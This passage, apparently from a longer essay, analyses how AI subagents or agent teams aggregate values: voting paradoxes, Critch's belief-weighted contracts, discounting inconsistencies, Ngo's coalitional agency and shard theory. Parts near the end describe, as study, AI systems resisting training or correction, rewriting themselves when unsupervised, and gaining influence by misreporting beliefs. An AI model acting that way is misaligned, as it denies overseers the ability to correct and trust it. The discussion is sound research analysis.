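An agenda setter can do harm with a single proposal. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had GPT-4.1 play three representatives, each instructed to get the most points for its own group. One of them chose the final offer and all three voted. If the offer failed, every group received a fallback payoff. In 12 games the groups' interests conflicted, and exactly one of the eight plans was better than the fallback for every group. Each game ran twice under each voting rule, once with the representatives' messages displayed and once without. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and all 15 left one group worse off than the fallback. Only two offers passed under unanimity, and both benefited every group.

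Ali then ran 60 games under unanimity with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B. In one game the fallback was worth 41, 42 and 42 points. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60, but the first offered one worth 77, 33 and 71. The second voted no, so everyone got the fallback. Majority rule would have passed the offer with the same votes.

In all 60 games, the representative that stood to lose had asked for a plan that benefited everyone, but such a plan passed in only six. When the proposer could see how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31, but picking one of the four plans at random would have put such a plan on the ballot about as often. The voters approved every plan they saw that benefited everyone, so the proposer was responsible for the missed agreements.

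The wording of a question can matter as much as the choice of options. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models a choice between individual and group interests, worded in two logically equivalent ways. The models chose option B in 4.3% of trials with one wording and 68.8% with the other. An agent that writes the ballot could therefore change the result without adding or removing any option.

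### Safe and legal, but rejected

Majority voting can also make a group contradict itself when its decisions are logically connected. Suppose a team may act only if a plan is both safe and legal, and its three reviewers judge as follows:

| | Safe? | Legal? | Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

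Each reviewer is consistent, but the team as a whole accepts that the plan is safe and legal and still refuses to act on it, a problem known as the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) traces it to legal scholars who noticed that a three-judge court could find that a contract was valid and that the defendant broke it, yet find the defendant not liable.

The contradiction can also build up over time. In one of List and Pettit's examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. When it votes on other spending in September, its members may reject the cuts that its earlier decisions require. Similarly, a team of agents that votes on each step of a long task could end up with inconsistent commitments.

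List and Pettit prove that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. They consider a group of at least two members who judge at least two independent claims, and also whether both claims are true together. Each member's judgments are complete (for every claim, the member accepts either it or its opposite), consistent, and closed under logic, so a member who accepts two claims also accepts what follows from them. No procedure can guarantee that the group's judgments have these three properties if it also meets three conditions:

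- It works for every possible combination of the members' judgments.
- It treats the members equally, so swapping two members' judgments changes nothing.
- It treats the claims equally. The group's verdict on a claim depends only on who accepts that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

The theorem resembles Kenneth Arrow's better-known result that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a few reasonable conditions at once. List and Pettit's companion paper, *Aggregating sets of judgments: two impossibility results compared*, explains that the two results are related but neither follows trivially from the other.

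### Larger majorities

One remedy for cycles is to require more than a simple majority. In the server example, every plan loses by two votes to one, so requiring more than two-thirds would break the cycle. But with three agents, that rule requires unanimity. Larger groups can also have cycles with larger majorities. If ten agents rank ten plans in the same rotating pattern, each plan loses to another by nine votes to one.

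*On 64%-Majority Rule* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1988) confirms that cycles are possible under any rule short of unanimity, but proves that requiring a 64% majority prevents them if the voters are similar enough. Roughly, this means that each voter prefers options closer to their own ideal, and that these ideals form a single cluster with no gaps.

The 64% figure comes from geometry. Suppose the voters' ideals are spread evenly over a triangle, and someone proposes to move away from its centre of gravity. The voters who gain all lie on one side of a straight line, and no line through the centre of gravity leaves more than five-ninths of the triangle on one side, so the proposal gets at most 56% of the vote. With more dimensions the limit rises, but it never exceeds 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%.

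The result is more reassuring for a large jury of similar models than for a small team of specialists. Three agents with distinct roles do not resemble a continuous distribution of voters, and two votes out of three (66.7%) are enough to pass a proposal under a 64% rule.

Requiring a larger majority can also prevent contradictions. List and Pettit report that a group voting on k claims stays consistent if it accepts a claim, or its opposite, only when more than (k − 1)/k of the members agree. For the three claims "safe", "legal" and "act", this means more than two-thirds, or at least four out of five reviewers.

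The drawback is that the group often can't decide. If only three of the five reviewers think a plan is safe, the team accepts neither that it is safe nor that it isn't. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, distinguish two versions of such rules. If only a change needs the larger majority, the rule favours whatever is already in place, as a veto does. If both sides need it, that bias goes away, but the group often reaches no verdict.

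### Fixed agendas and premises first

A designer can instead fix the order of the votes. If A always faces B before the winner faces C, the three agents will choose C every time. The system passes the repetition test of value stability, but only because the designer picked the winner by setting the order. Two of the three agents still prefer B to C.

In *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979), Kenneth Shepsle's approach is to vote on one dimension at a time. In the example with testing and documentation, the middle preference is 20 hours for each, so the team settles on (20, 20) and no proposal to change just one of the figures can pass. But the agents can't vote on packages, so the second and third agents can't propose (24, 24), even though both would prefer it.

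Another way to limit agenda control is to separate proposing from voting. In *Propose or Vote* (2025), each member must choose one or the other. If more than two want to propose, a random draw picks two of them, and the members who aren't proposing choose between the two proposals. In some of the paper's equilibria, members with middle preferences make the proposals, but with an even number of members, other equilibria produce more extreme results.

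For connected judgments, the usual remedy is to vote on the premises and derive the conclusion from the results. The three reviewers would then act, since a majority judges the plan safe and a majority judges it legal. This avoids the contradiction, but it can produce a decision that every member opposes. In List and Pettit's example, employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three employees doubts a different one of these claims, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each claim has a two-to-one majority, so the group gives up the pay rise.

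Members may also disagree about which claims are the premises. One reviewer may check a plan's parts to decide whether the plan is safe, while another may be sure that the whole plan is unsafe and conclude that some part must be at fault.

The group could instead let one member settle contradictions, as a coordinating agent might, but this would give that member's values extra weight. Alternatively, the members' views may happen to line up from left to right, so that for every claim, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the results of majority voting then match the judgments of the member in the middle, which are consistent. Discussion might bring members closer to this pattern, but it can also change their values.

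### When the voting rule changes the result

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, tested how much the choice of rule matters for questions of value. Simulated jurors, each represented by a small reward model, ranked possible answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. Freedman gave the jurors moral priorities meant to resemble those of the 16th, 20th or 21st century, and compared four rules:

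- Plurality picks the answer with the most first choices.
- Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes.
- Borda count gives an answer a point for every answer a juror ranks below it.
- Copeland's method picks the answer that beats the most others in pairwise majority votes.

When all 30 jurors came from one century, the four voting rules picked the same answer in seven of nine cases. When the jury mixed the three centuries, the rules agreed on only one of the three questions. On the other two, gender equality and marriage, plurality and instant runoff picked the answer favoured by the 16th-century jury, while Borda and Copeland picked the one favoured by the 20th-century jury. This is probably because the 16th-century jurors agreed closely with one another, so their first choices were concentrated on one answer. Drawing a new jury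 could also change the result. On those two questions, each rule's most common winner won 41% to 80% of draws. The jurors and their values were invented, so the experiment demonstrates the effect but doesn't show how large it would be in practice.

Developers who train one reward model on many people's preferences also use a voting rule, whether or not they mean to. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) explains that the standard method acts like a Borda count. In its example of five people, three rank blue first, red second and green third, while two rank red first, green second and blue third. A majority prefers blue, but red gets 7 Borda points to blue's 6, so the trained model would favour red.

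When a language model combines several people's ratings, the users may not notice that it has chosen the rule for combining them. Suppose two people rate one restaurant 9 and 3 and another 5 and 5. The first has the higher total, but the second is better for the less satisfied person. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, Du (2026) gave three models many problems on which these two criteria favour different options. If the users didn't say who should choose the rule, the models still recommended one option in 93% to 98% of cases. If the users kept that choice for themselves, the models almost always asked which rule to use. If the users left it to the model, all three always chose an option but differed in how often they favoured each rule's winner. Replacing the model could therefore change the group's choice even if every rating stayed the same.

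### Christian List on swarms of agents

In an October 2026 interview with Franklin and Rachman, published as *Q&A: Christian List on Swarms*, List discussed whether a group of AI agents can itself be an agent. He said the group must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to act on its environment to pursue them. A company can meet these conditions, but a crowd moving through a square does not. Matija Franklin, a Google DeepMind researcher, asked whether recent multi-agent systems showed early signs of group agency. List called the developments scary for society but fascinating to study, then turned to the benefits of combining judgments. He described a 1990s study in which a hypothetical student who gave the class's most common answer to every exam question did much better than the average real student.

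That advantage depends on the members' errors being fairly independent, which language models' errors often are not. Majority voting also faces the discursive dilemma, in which a swarm that votes separately on every question may reach incoherent judgments even if each agent's own judgments are coherent. To rule this out, the swarm would have to give up one of the conditions in List and Pettit's theorem, for example by giving some questions priority over others.

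List also compares AI systems with corporations, which he regards as an older kind of artificial agent. When a company causes harm and no individual is clearly responsible, a court can hold the company itself liable and take its assets. List thinks this offers a template for dealing with harm caused by AI systems, but he leaves open how anyone would punish an AI system.

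## Weighted compromise: how the weights change over time

A majority vote counts which option each part prefers but ignores how strong the preference is. A system can instead multiply each part's utility by a weight, add the results and choose the option with the highest total, which rules out cycles. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under certain assumptions, a weighted sum is the only way to combine utilities.

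### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem is about choices between gambles, where a certain outcome counts as a gamble with one possible result. It has three assumptions:

- Each part maximises expected utility. A part does so if it can rank all gambles consistently and its rankings satisfy two further conditions, which *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* calls independence and continuity. Independence means that mixing the same chance of a third gamble into two others never changes which of them is better. Continuity means that no outcome is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.
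- The system as a whole also maximises expected utility.
- If every part is indifferent between two gambles, the system is indifferent too.

It follows that the system's utility is a constant plus w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …, with one fixed weight for each part.

Suppose plan P is worth 4 to a speed part and 0 to a caution part, plan Q is worth 0 and 4, and plan R is worth 2 to each. A coin toss between P and Q has an expected utility of 2 for both parts, so both are indifferent between the toss and R. The system must be indifferent as well, so its utility for R must be halfway between its utilities for P and Q. A system that scored each plan by its lowest utility would score P and Q at 0 and R at 2, so it would prefer R to the toss even though neither part does. The same reasoning applies to any mixture of options, and only a weighted sum of the parts' utilities makes the system indifferent whenever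 all the parts are.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. They need not be positive, as Pitis (2023) points out in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. If everyone except a sociopath is indifferent between two options, the third assumption allows the system to choose whichever one the sociopath dislikes. All the weights are positive under the stronger assumption that the system must prefer an option if at least one part prefers it and no part objects.

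Once someone has set the weights, they apply in every situation. The system then has one utility function, and, like the realistic agent described by Everitt and colleagues, it has a reason to keep that function when it can rewrite itself. The parts may still disagree, but their disagreement no longer affects what the system pursues. This goal would be very stable if the parts also agreed about how likely events are and how much the future matters.

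### Weights that follow the better predictor

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Zuber (2015) extended the analysis to a broad class of models of choice under uncertainty and found that consistent aggregation is impossible unless all the individuals and the decision-maker maximise expected utility and share the same beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asked what two parties with different beliefs should want from a machine that acts for both.

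In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the second policy, which is in effect a bet on the colour.

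A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this policy. If Alice's weight is r, giving her the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20. The colour doesn't affect these totals, so the robot splits the cake whenever r is between one third and two thirds, and otherwise gives the whole cake to the same person every time. At exactly one third, splitting ties with giving Bob everything, so the robot could use the colour to break the tie, but Alice would still never get more than half.

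Critch looked for policies that are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one party without being worse for the other. He proved that a policy has this property exactly when, for some starting weights, it does two things at every step. It uses each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action would serve that party, and it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to what the machine has observed. After rescaling so that the weights add up to 1,

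new weight of part i = wᵢpᵢ / (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂)

where pᵢ is the probability that part i gave to the observation. Suppose two parts start with equal weights, and each night the first gives a probability of 0.9 to a backup succeeding while the second gives it 0.5.

| What happens | First part: weight × probability | Second part: weight × probability | First part's new weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
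| One success | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Two successes | 0.405 | 0.125 | 0.76 |
| Two successes, then a failure | 0.0405 | 0.0625 | 0.39 |

Both parts have a reason to accept this arrangement. Before the first night, the first part expects its weight to become 0.64 with probability 0.9 or 0.17 with probability 0.1, which averages about 0.595. The second part expects its weight to become 0.36 or 0.83 with equal probability, which also averages about 0.595. Each expects its own influence to grow and the other's to shrink. If they had the same beliefs, they would give every observation the same probability, the weights would never change, and Critch's result would reduce to Harsanyi's.

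The proof uses an imaginary coin that lands on each party's side with a probability equal to that party's starting weight. The result determines both whose beliefs about the world are true and whose utility counts. A machine that can't see the result would infer it from its observations, and by Bayes' rule its confidence in each side would change just as the weights do. Because the coin is imaginary, the machine isn't learning whose values are correct. But Critch suggests that a person who combined several outlooks in this way might experience the shift as finding the answer to a moral question.

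### A robot that changes its destination

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small agent that follows this rule. It moves around a grid that represents a frozen lake. One principal (their term for a party) wants it to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the agent slips on 20% of its moves.

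In a world where every move succeeded, the agent set off for goal 2, but after eight moves it turned and went to goal 1. The first principal had given those eight successes a probability of 1, while the second had given them 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, so the ratio of their weights had shifted about sixfold in the first principal's favor. In a slippery world, the agent happened to slip on its first move. The first principal had considered that impossible, so its weight fell to zero and could never recover.

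Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing principal would expect at each point by running 100 simulations from each position under that principal's beliefs. In the first run, the second principal's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. The researchers note that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, similarly say that such contracts could make negotiations more successful, provided the parties still uphold them after the bets are settled.

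The paper's peer reviewers questioned whether people would sign at all. One review published by NeurIPS (2018) argues that people often prefer a fair deal to a Pareto-optimal one that favours the other side. Critch acknowledges that Pareto-optimality is a weak requirement, since a machine that serves one party and ignores the other can meet it.

The parties must also know each other's beliefs. Lying can sometimes raise the weight a party expects to have, although another reviewer thought the rule would discourage lying because a party gains influence by supplying a model that predicts well. If the first part in the table claimed to be certain of success, its weight after one night would be 0.67 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. Based on its real beliefs, it would expect a weight of 0.60 on average, slightly more than if it reported them honestly. Critch lists getting honest reports among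 the problems still to be solved.

A more basic objection is that Alice and Bob can't both be right about the bet. Each expects 27, but whatever colour the cake is, one gets 30 and the other gets nothing. If their utilities share a scale, the total is 30, compared with 40 from splitting the cake. Pitis argues that the bargain serves the group badly when the machine knows more than the people it acts for, and that it would be better to try to reconcile their beliefs. A designer who controls all the parts could do this by giving them the same evidence or by merging their probabilities into one distribution. Critch's result assumes that the parties still disagree after such efforts, and after each has taken the other's opinion into account.

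### Drift or a kept promise

The robot on the lake pursued one goal for eight moves and then another, so its behaviour fails the duration test of value stability. But drift is a change that nobody decided on, whereas both principals agreed to the rule before the robot moved, and the policy never changed. In that respect the robot is like an employee who stops work on a project when the money runs out, as the contract requires.

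Someone who knows the contract can check whether a system is following it. In the backup example, the first part's weight should be 0.64 after one success. If the system behaves as though the weight were 0.9, the contract doesn't explain the change. Someone who sees only the system's actions would find it much harder to tell a settled bet from drift.

Keeping the contract may still be bad for the people who built the system. The rule rewards accurate prediction, and a part can predict well and have terrible values. The rule can also reduce the influence of warnings about rare events. Suppose a caution part and a speed part start with equal weights, and each night the caution part gives a 5% chance of a serious failure while the speed part gives 1%. After 30 nights without a failure, the caution part's weight has fallen to 0.22, even though such a run is unsurprising if the true risk is 3%.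 If a failure then occurs, the weight rises to 0.59, but by then the records may be gone. A designer who included the caution part to prevent that failure would want its weight to stay where it was.

The designer's decision therefore matters more than the parts' consent. A change in weights carries out that decision if the designer chose the rule and understood its effects. But the designer could reasonably call the result drift if the parts settled on the rule by bargaining, as committee members might when they trade away their vetoes.

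### Parts that differ in patience

Weights can cause problems even when the parts agree on every fact. A discount factor is the value an agent places on a benefit one year away, as a fraction of what it would be worth if received now. With a factor of 0.95, a benefit of 100 next year is worth 95 now, and a benefit of 100 in two years is worth about 90. An agent that uses the same factor every year is time-consistent, meaning that if it plans to wait for a larger benefit, it will still want to wait when the time comes.

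A group of agents may be inconsistent over time even if each one discounts the future at a constant rate. Suppose an impatient part has a yearly discount factor of 0.5, a patient part has a factor of 0.95, and the system weights them equally.

| Option | Value to the impatient part | Value to the patient part | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 now | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 130 next year | 65 | 123.5 | 94 |
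| 100 in year 10 | 0.1 | 59.9 | 30 |
| 130 in year 11 | 0.06 | 73.9 | 37 |

The system takes 100 now over 130 next year, but it plans to choose 130 in year 11 over 100 in year 10. Anything ten years away hardly matters to the impatient part, so the patient part's preference determines that choice almost alone. In year 10, the choice matters to the impatient part again. If the weights are still equal, the system faces the choice in the first two rows and takes the 100, even though neither part's preferences have changed.

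Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that any weighted sum of parts with different discount factors is biased towards the present in this way if at least two parts have positive weights. If the parts' factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group values a benefit t years away at 1/(1 + t) of what it would be worth now. The group therefore discounts hyperbolically, even though each part discounts at a constant rate. Hyperbolic discounting is a standard model of human impatience, in which people are much more reluctant to wait from today until tomorrow than from one distant day to the next.

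Giving the group a single compromise discount factor, an obvious remedy, can make it reject plans that all its parts prefer. In an extreme case adapted from Jackson and Yariv, one part has a factor of 0, the other has a factor of 1, and the group uses 0.5. The first plan yields 10 in each of three years. The second yields 11, then 4, then 16. The impatient part cares only about the first year, so it prefers the second plan by 11 to 10. The patient part adds up all three years and also prefers the second plan, by 31 to 30. The group values the first plan at 10 + 5 + 2.5 = 17.5 and the second at 11 + 2 + 4 = 17, so it picks the first plan, which neither part prefers.

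Their main theorem generalises this. If a group's ranking of plans is smooth and time-consistent, and the group follows its members whenever they all agree, then its discount factor must be that of one member. If no two members have the same factor, that member is a dictator, meaning that only their preferences count. Voting doesn't solve the problem either, because it leads to cycles over such plans. In *Collective Time Preferences*, Jackson and Yariv apply the result to show that a single decision-maker with several "personalities" must also be time-inconsistent. An AI system with subagents would fit that description.

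### A plan that never begins

Reversals can leave a system with the worst of its available plans. Pitis gives the example of an agent with two objectives. Play is worth 0.5 per day with a daily discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 per day with a factor of 0.9. Adding the two values gives these totals:

| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
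| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and intends to start work tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same four plans with the same values, so it plays again. It does this every day and ends up with the plan it ranked last. It would make the same choice on every run, so checking for consistency across runs wouldn't reveal the problem. A tester would have to compare its plans with its later actions.

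Jackson and Yariv also ran laboratory experiments in which people chose on behalf of others with different discount factors. Three quarters of these planners showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent. The experiments used tokens of different colours to represent different periods, without actual delays, and each recipient's discount factor set the exchange rate between colours and cash.

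Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that this design can't detect a broken plan. An experimenter would have to let the planner choose, carry out the first part of the choice, and then ask again. The participants ranked early pairs of options differently from late ones, as one would expect from the table with years 10 and 11, but nobody observed them going back on a decision.

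### Shifting weights as a form of commitment

Millner and Heal argue that the theorem relies on an extra assumption, that the group evaluates the future in the same way at every date. Without that assumption, a group can take all its members into account and still keep to its plans. To do so, it has to multiply each member's weight by that member's discount factor every year and then rescale the weights.

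In the example with factors of 0.5 and 0.95, the impatient part's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.34 after one year and to less than 0.002 after ten. In year 10 the system values 130 a year later at about 123, so it waits as planned. It keeps its plan only because the weights change. Fixed weights, which seemed to guarantee a stable goal, would have made it reverse the plan. Unlike the weights in Critch's rule, these don't depend on which part turns out to be right. They always shift towards the more patient part, at a rate everyone can calculate in advance.

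Pitis reached the same rule for AI systems that learn from rewards. Designers usually make the reward depend only on the current situation and action. Pitis proved that no such reward can combine objectives with arbitrary discount factors and satisfy all the conditions above, so the reward must also depend on the past. The system only needs to remember one extra number per objective, which records how that objective's weight has changed. In the example of work and play, one day of play multiplies the weight of play by 0.5 and the weight of work by 0.9, which is enough to make the agent start work on the second day.

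Whether the shift is fair depends on what the parts are. Millner and Heal imagine 60-year-old twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who still gave them equal weights would take half of Bertha's remaining money and give it to Ada. Most people would find that unfair, because Ada has already had her share. An impatient part whose preferences an AI system followed early on is in a similar position to Ada.

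The argument is weaker when the parts change. Millner and Heal contrast the twins with a country where each generation must decide how much oil to extract. Each generation is likely to follow its own opinions, whatever earlier generations planned. A company that replaces the models in an agent team every few months is more like the country than the twins, since the new models did not benefit from the earlier bargain.

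There is some evidence that lasting groups behave as Millner and Heal describe. Adams and colleagues studied household spending and rejected the model in which a household uses one discount factor and fixed weights. Their data gave considerable support to a model in which the weights change over time. They took this as a sign of time inconsistency, but Millner and Heal interpret it as couples keeping to a plan that takes account of what each partner has already enjoyed.

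### Who would enforce the plan?

Jackson and Yariv conclude that groups without a dictator need commitment devices or will reverse their decisions. A household, for example, might put its savings in an account that it can't open for ten years. An AI system could store its shifting weights and act on them, but something must stop its parts from resetting the weights.

The system itself has a reason to set up such a device at the start, because in year 0 it values waiting in year 10 at 37 and not waiting at 30. If it can rewrite its own code, it will want a successor that is sure to wait. This is why a system that resets its weights every year fails the self-modification test, while one that has locked in the schedule passes.

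The lock lets the first day's preferences control everything that follows, so if the designers chose the wrong starting weights, the system will resist a correction. Pitis proposes a partial commitment, in which the influence of past weights fades gradually. In one simulation, the agent's preference slowly shifts from playing daily to playing only occasionally. Judged by the agent's first-day preferences, the result is worth 2.635 with no commitment. It is worth 3.200 with full commitment, but the agent works forever and ignores its new preference. When each step keeps 90% of the influence of past weights, the result is worth 3.105, and the agent plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step, as it now prefers.

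Even a partial commitment needs a lasting record. If a team of agents starts each day from the same instructions, with no memory of earlier weights, the compromise resets daily whether or not the agents want it to. If they do keep a record, whoever can edit it controls the compromise. A coordinating agent could guard the record, but if that agent also cares about the outcome, it has its own degree of patience and may favour one side.

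The parts could instead require unanimous consent for any change to the record. In year 10, the impatient part would like to take the 100, which is worth 35 more to it than waiting. The patient part would lose 23.5, so it would refuse. But if the impatient part can offer something that is worth 30 to the patient part and makes itself 30 worse off, both gain by breaking the plan.

A person outside the system could control whether the weights change, and refuse to change them merely for the parts' convenience. That person could also correct mistakes in the weights, which the parts can't be relied on to do and which would be impossible if the weights were permanently fixed. The plan would then be only as stable as the person's judgement, and someone who reconsiders the weights every year may bring back the reversals that fixing them was meant to prevent.

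## Disagreeing parts inside a single trained network

A single trained network may contain disagreeing parts, but researchers have to infer them from its training or its behaviour. Training adjusts the network's billions of parameters together, so nobody can list its parts and ask each one what it would do, as an engineer can with a team of agents.

### Goals that bargain

In *Coalitional agency*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggests treating an agent's goals as members of a coalition. An agent usually has a reason to protect its goals, but it understands them through concepts that may change as it learns. Ngo's example is a medieval believer who wants above all to reach heaven, then concludes that heaven and souls don't exist. The believer could drop the goal or adapt it, for instance by trying to avoid torture while alive. To keep the goal unchanged, the believer would have to act on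 increasingly convoluted guesses about what to do if God existed after all.

Ngo makes three assumptions about how an agent deals with this tension:

- Goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and pursue their own interests, including their own survival.
- The agent also has a higher-level goal of making its other goals more systematic. Bargaining between this goal and the others shapes how the others develop.
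- Outside incentives don't dominate the agent's behaviour, but they affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily goals can make binding agreements.

If this is right, an agent's goals will change over time, but the result will depend heavily on the goals it started with. A crude early goal can stay influential after other goals have become far more sophisticated, because it gained influence first. Ngo offers this as an alternative to the prediction that increasingly intelligent AI systems will simplify their goals until they maximise something trivial. Goals with enough bargaining power might prevent that simplification.

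Ngo himself raises an objection to each assumption. The first is that researchers still debate whether whole AI systems understand their situation, so the claim is more speculative for subagents. He finds it plausible for large ones, such as a subagent that corresponds to a whole worldview, and less so for smaller ones. The second is that training changes a network without its consent. Ngo replies that a capable AI could influence its training by choosing the data, by controlling what it explores, or by persuading people to change the procedure. The third is that nothing obvious makes an agreement between subagents binding. A later version of an agent might lose a lot by keeping an old promise, and the earlier version would have been too limited to predict whether the later one would keep it. Ngo hopes that agents would keep old commitments because they want their own future versions to do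 the same, but he doesn't show that they would.

Ngo describes the idea as speculative and vague, and it doesn't fit every agent. A basic chess program has one rule for scoring positions and another for searching through moves, but it has no goals that could bargain with each other. A coalition of subagents that worked smoothly might also be indistinguishable from an agent with a single goal. The idea would matter most when bargaining positions shift. Ngo suggests that a subagent with human-friendly goals could gain influence because it could warn people about the others, even if it never did. If so, an AI's priorities might change once people stopped supervising it, even without retraining.

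### Values that resist training

Shard theory gives a more specific account of where such parts come from. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises the version by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who describe human values as "shards". A shard is an influence on decisions that past rewards have strengthened and that becomes active in certain situations. When someone sees a friend smile, for example, the brain reinforces the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet up. After this has happened enough times, the person has a friendship shard.

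Turner applied the theory to AI in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, a 2022 story about an AI whose developers reward it for approaching diamonds. He invented the details to make the idea concrete and expected many of them to be wrong. The AI ends up with a shard for acquiring diamonds, which is active in most situations, and one for looking at diamonds, which is active only when some are nearby. It also has a shard for seeking power and weaker shards for things like winning games and gaining human approval.

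In the story, the AI comes to protect its values from further training in three steps:

1. Reward strengthens whatever computations led the AI to a diamond, so the diamond shard comes to dominate its decisions.
2. As the AI becomes more capable, it learns to predict its own behaviour, including which situations activate which shards and how training will change them.
3. When it considers a plan that would weaken its interest in diamonds, it predicts that the plan would lead to fewer diamonds, and the diamond shard steers it away.

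The chess agent that refuses to replace its utility function reasons in much the same way, but the AI in the story reasons like this only while its diamond shard is in control. Seeking power helps with many tasks, so training keeps strengthening the power-seeking shard too. Once the AI is in use, new situations may activate different shards from those that dominated in training. A shard that is briefly in control could even lead the AI to quickly modify itself in that shard's favour, which Turner calls an "internal coup". The AI guards against these dangers by limiting how strongly each shard can act, testing changes on copies of itself, and returning to an earlier version if its values shift.

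Turner's story ends with what he calls a values handshake. If the AI stops to look at nearby diamonds, it may miss a chance to acquire a hundred more elsewhere. Acquiring those first and looking at the nearby ones afterwards would satisfy both shards. The AI therefore rewrites itself to make such trades consistently, and ends up with a single stable utility function. As in Wentworth and Lorell's contract between committee members, bargaining ends the disagreement. But the bargaining includes only the shards that are active at the time. If the shard for human approval is active only around people, and the AI rewrites itself when nobody is there, that value may not affect the result.

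The story depends on early values keeping their lead. One reader doubted that they would, because each update changes a very large network only slightly, and training may strengthen every computation that helps instead of favouring those already strong. Turner also leaves open whether a value would survive a change of concepts. An AI that thinks it is a robot may discover that it runs on servers in several places, and it is unclear what being near a diamond would mean to it then. *Value drift threat models* adds that an AI with a thousand shards would not be safe just because one of them matched human values, since training shaped all of them together to score well on some metric.

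### When every part gains from joining

In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) model a coalition mathematically by treating each part as a probability distribution over possible outcomes. A part's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, so it favours outcomes to which it gives more probability. They chose the logarithm because language models learn by maximising the log-probability of their training text.

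They compare two ways of combining the parts, where the weights β add up to 1:

linear pool: P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + β₂P₂(o) + …

logarithmic pool: P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Linear pooling has the same effect as picking one part at random, according to the weights, and sampling from its distribution. In logarithmic pooling, an outcome that one part rates as almost impossible gets a low probability even if another part rates it as likely. A network does logarithmic pooling when it adds up scores from several sources and converts the total into probabilities, as many networks do in their final layer.

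A part gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own. Suppose two equally weighted parts both favour plan A, but one ranks B second and the other ranks C second.

| Distribution | A | B | C | Expected utility for each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First part alone | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | −0.54 |
| Second part alone | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 | −0.54 |
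| Linear pool | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.81 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.51 |

The logarithmic pool benefits both parts because it makes their shared favourite plan more likely. The linear pool leaves both worse off, since it makes each part's least favourite plan ten times as likely.

Lee and colleagues prove that a linear pool can never make one part better off without making another worse off. The reason follows from a formula for each part's gain:

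gain of part i = H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

H measures how spread out a distribution is. KL measures how far the pool is from the part's own distribution, and it is never negative. A linear mixture is always at least as spread out as its members are on average. The weighted average of the gains therefore can't be positive.

With only two possible outcomes, logarithmic pooling can't benefit both parts either if they disagree. If one part assigns a 60% probability to approving a plan and the other assigns 90%, pooling them with equal weights gives 79%. The first part gains, but the second loses. With three or more outcomes, all the parts can sometimes gain, but some sets of parts are so incompatible that at least one loses whatever the weights are. A part may also gain from joining a coalition while one of its own subagents loses.

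These results are weaker evidence about real bargaining than they appear. The model assumes that a part acting alone chooses at random from its distribution, so in the table it picks plan A only 80% of the time. If it always picked A, its utility would be −0.22, which is better than under either pool. The logarithmic pool helps mainly by making the parts more decisive, and each part could become more decisive without pooling. The model also treats predicting an outcome as favouring it, although a forecaster who expects rain may not want it.

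Researchers also cannot use the model to tell whether a particular network contains parts. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of different parts, so a researcher could describe almost any network as a coalition. Lee and colleagues say that their parts need not correspond to any circuit or persona inside a trained network.

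### A good persona and its opposite

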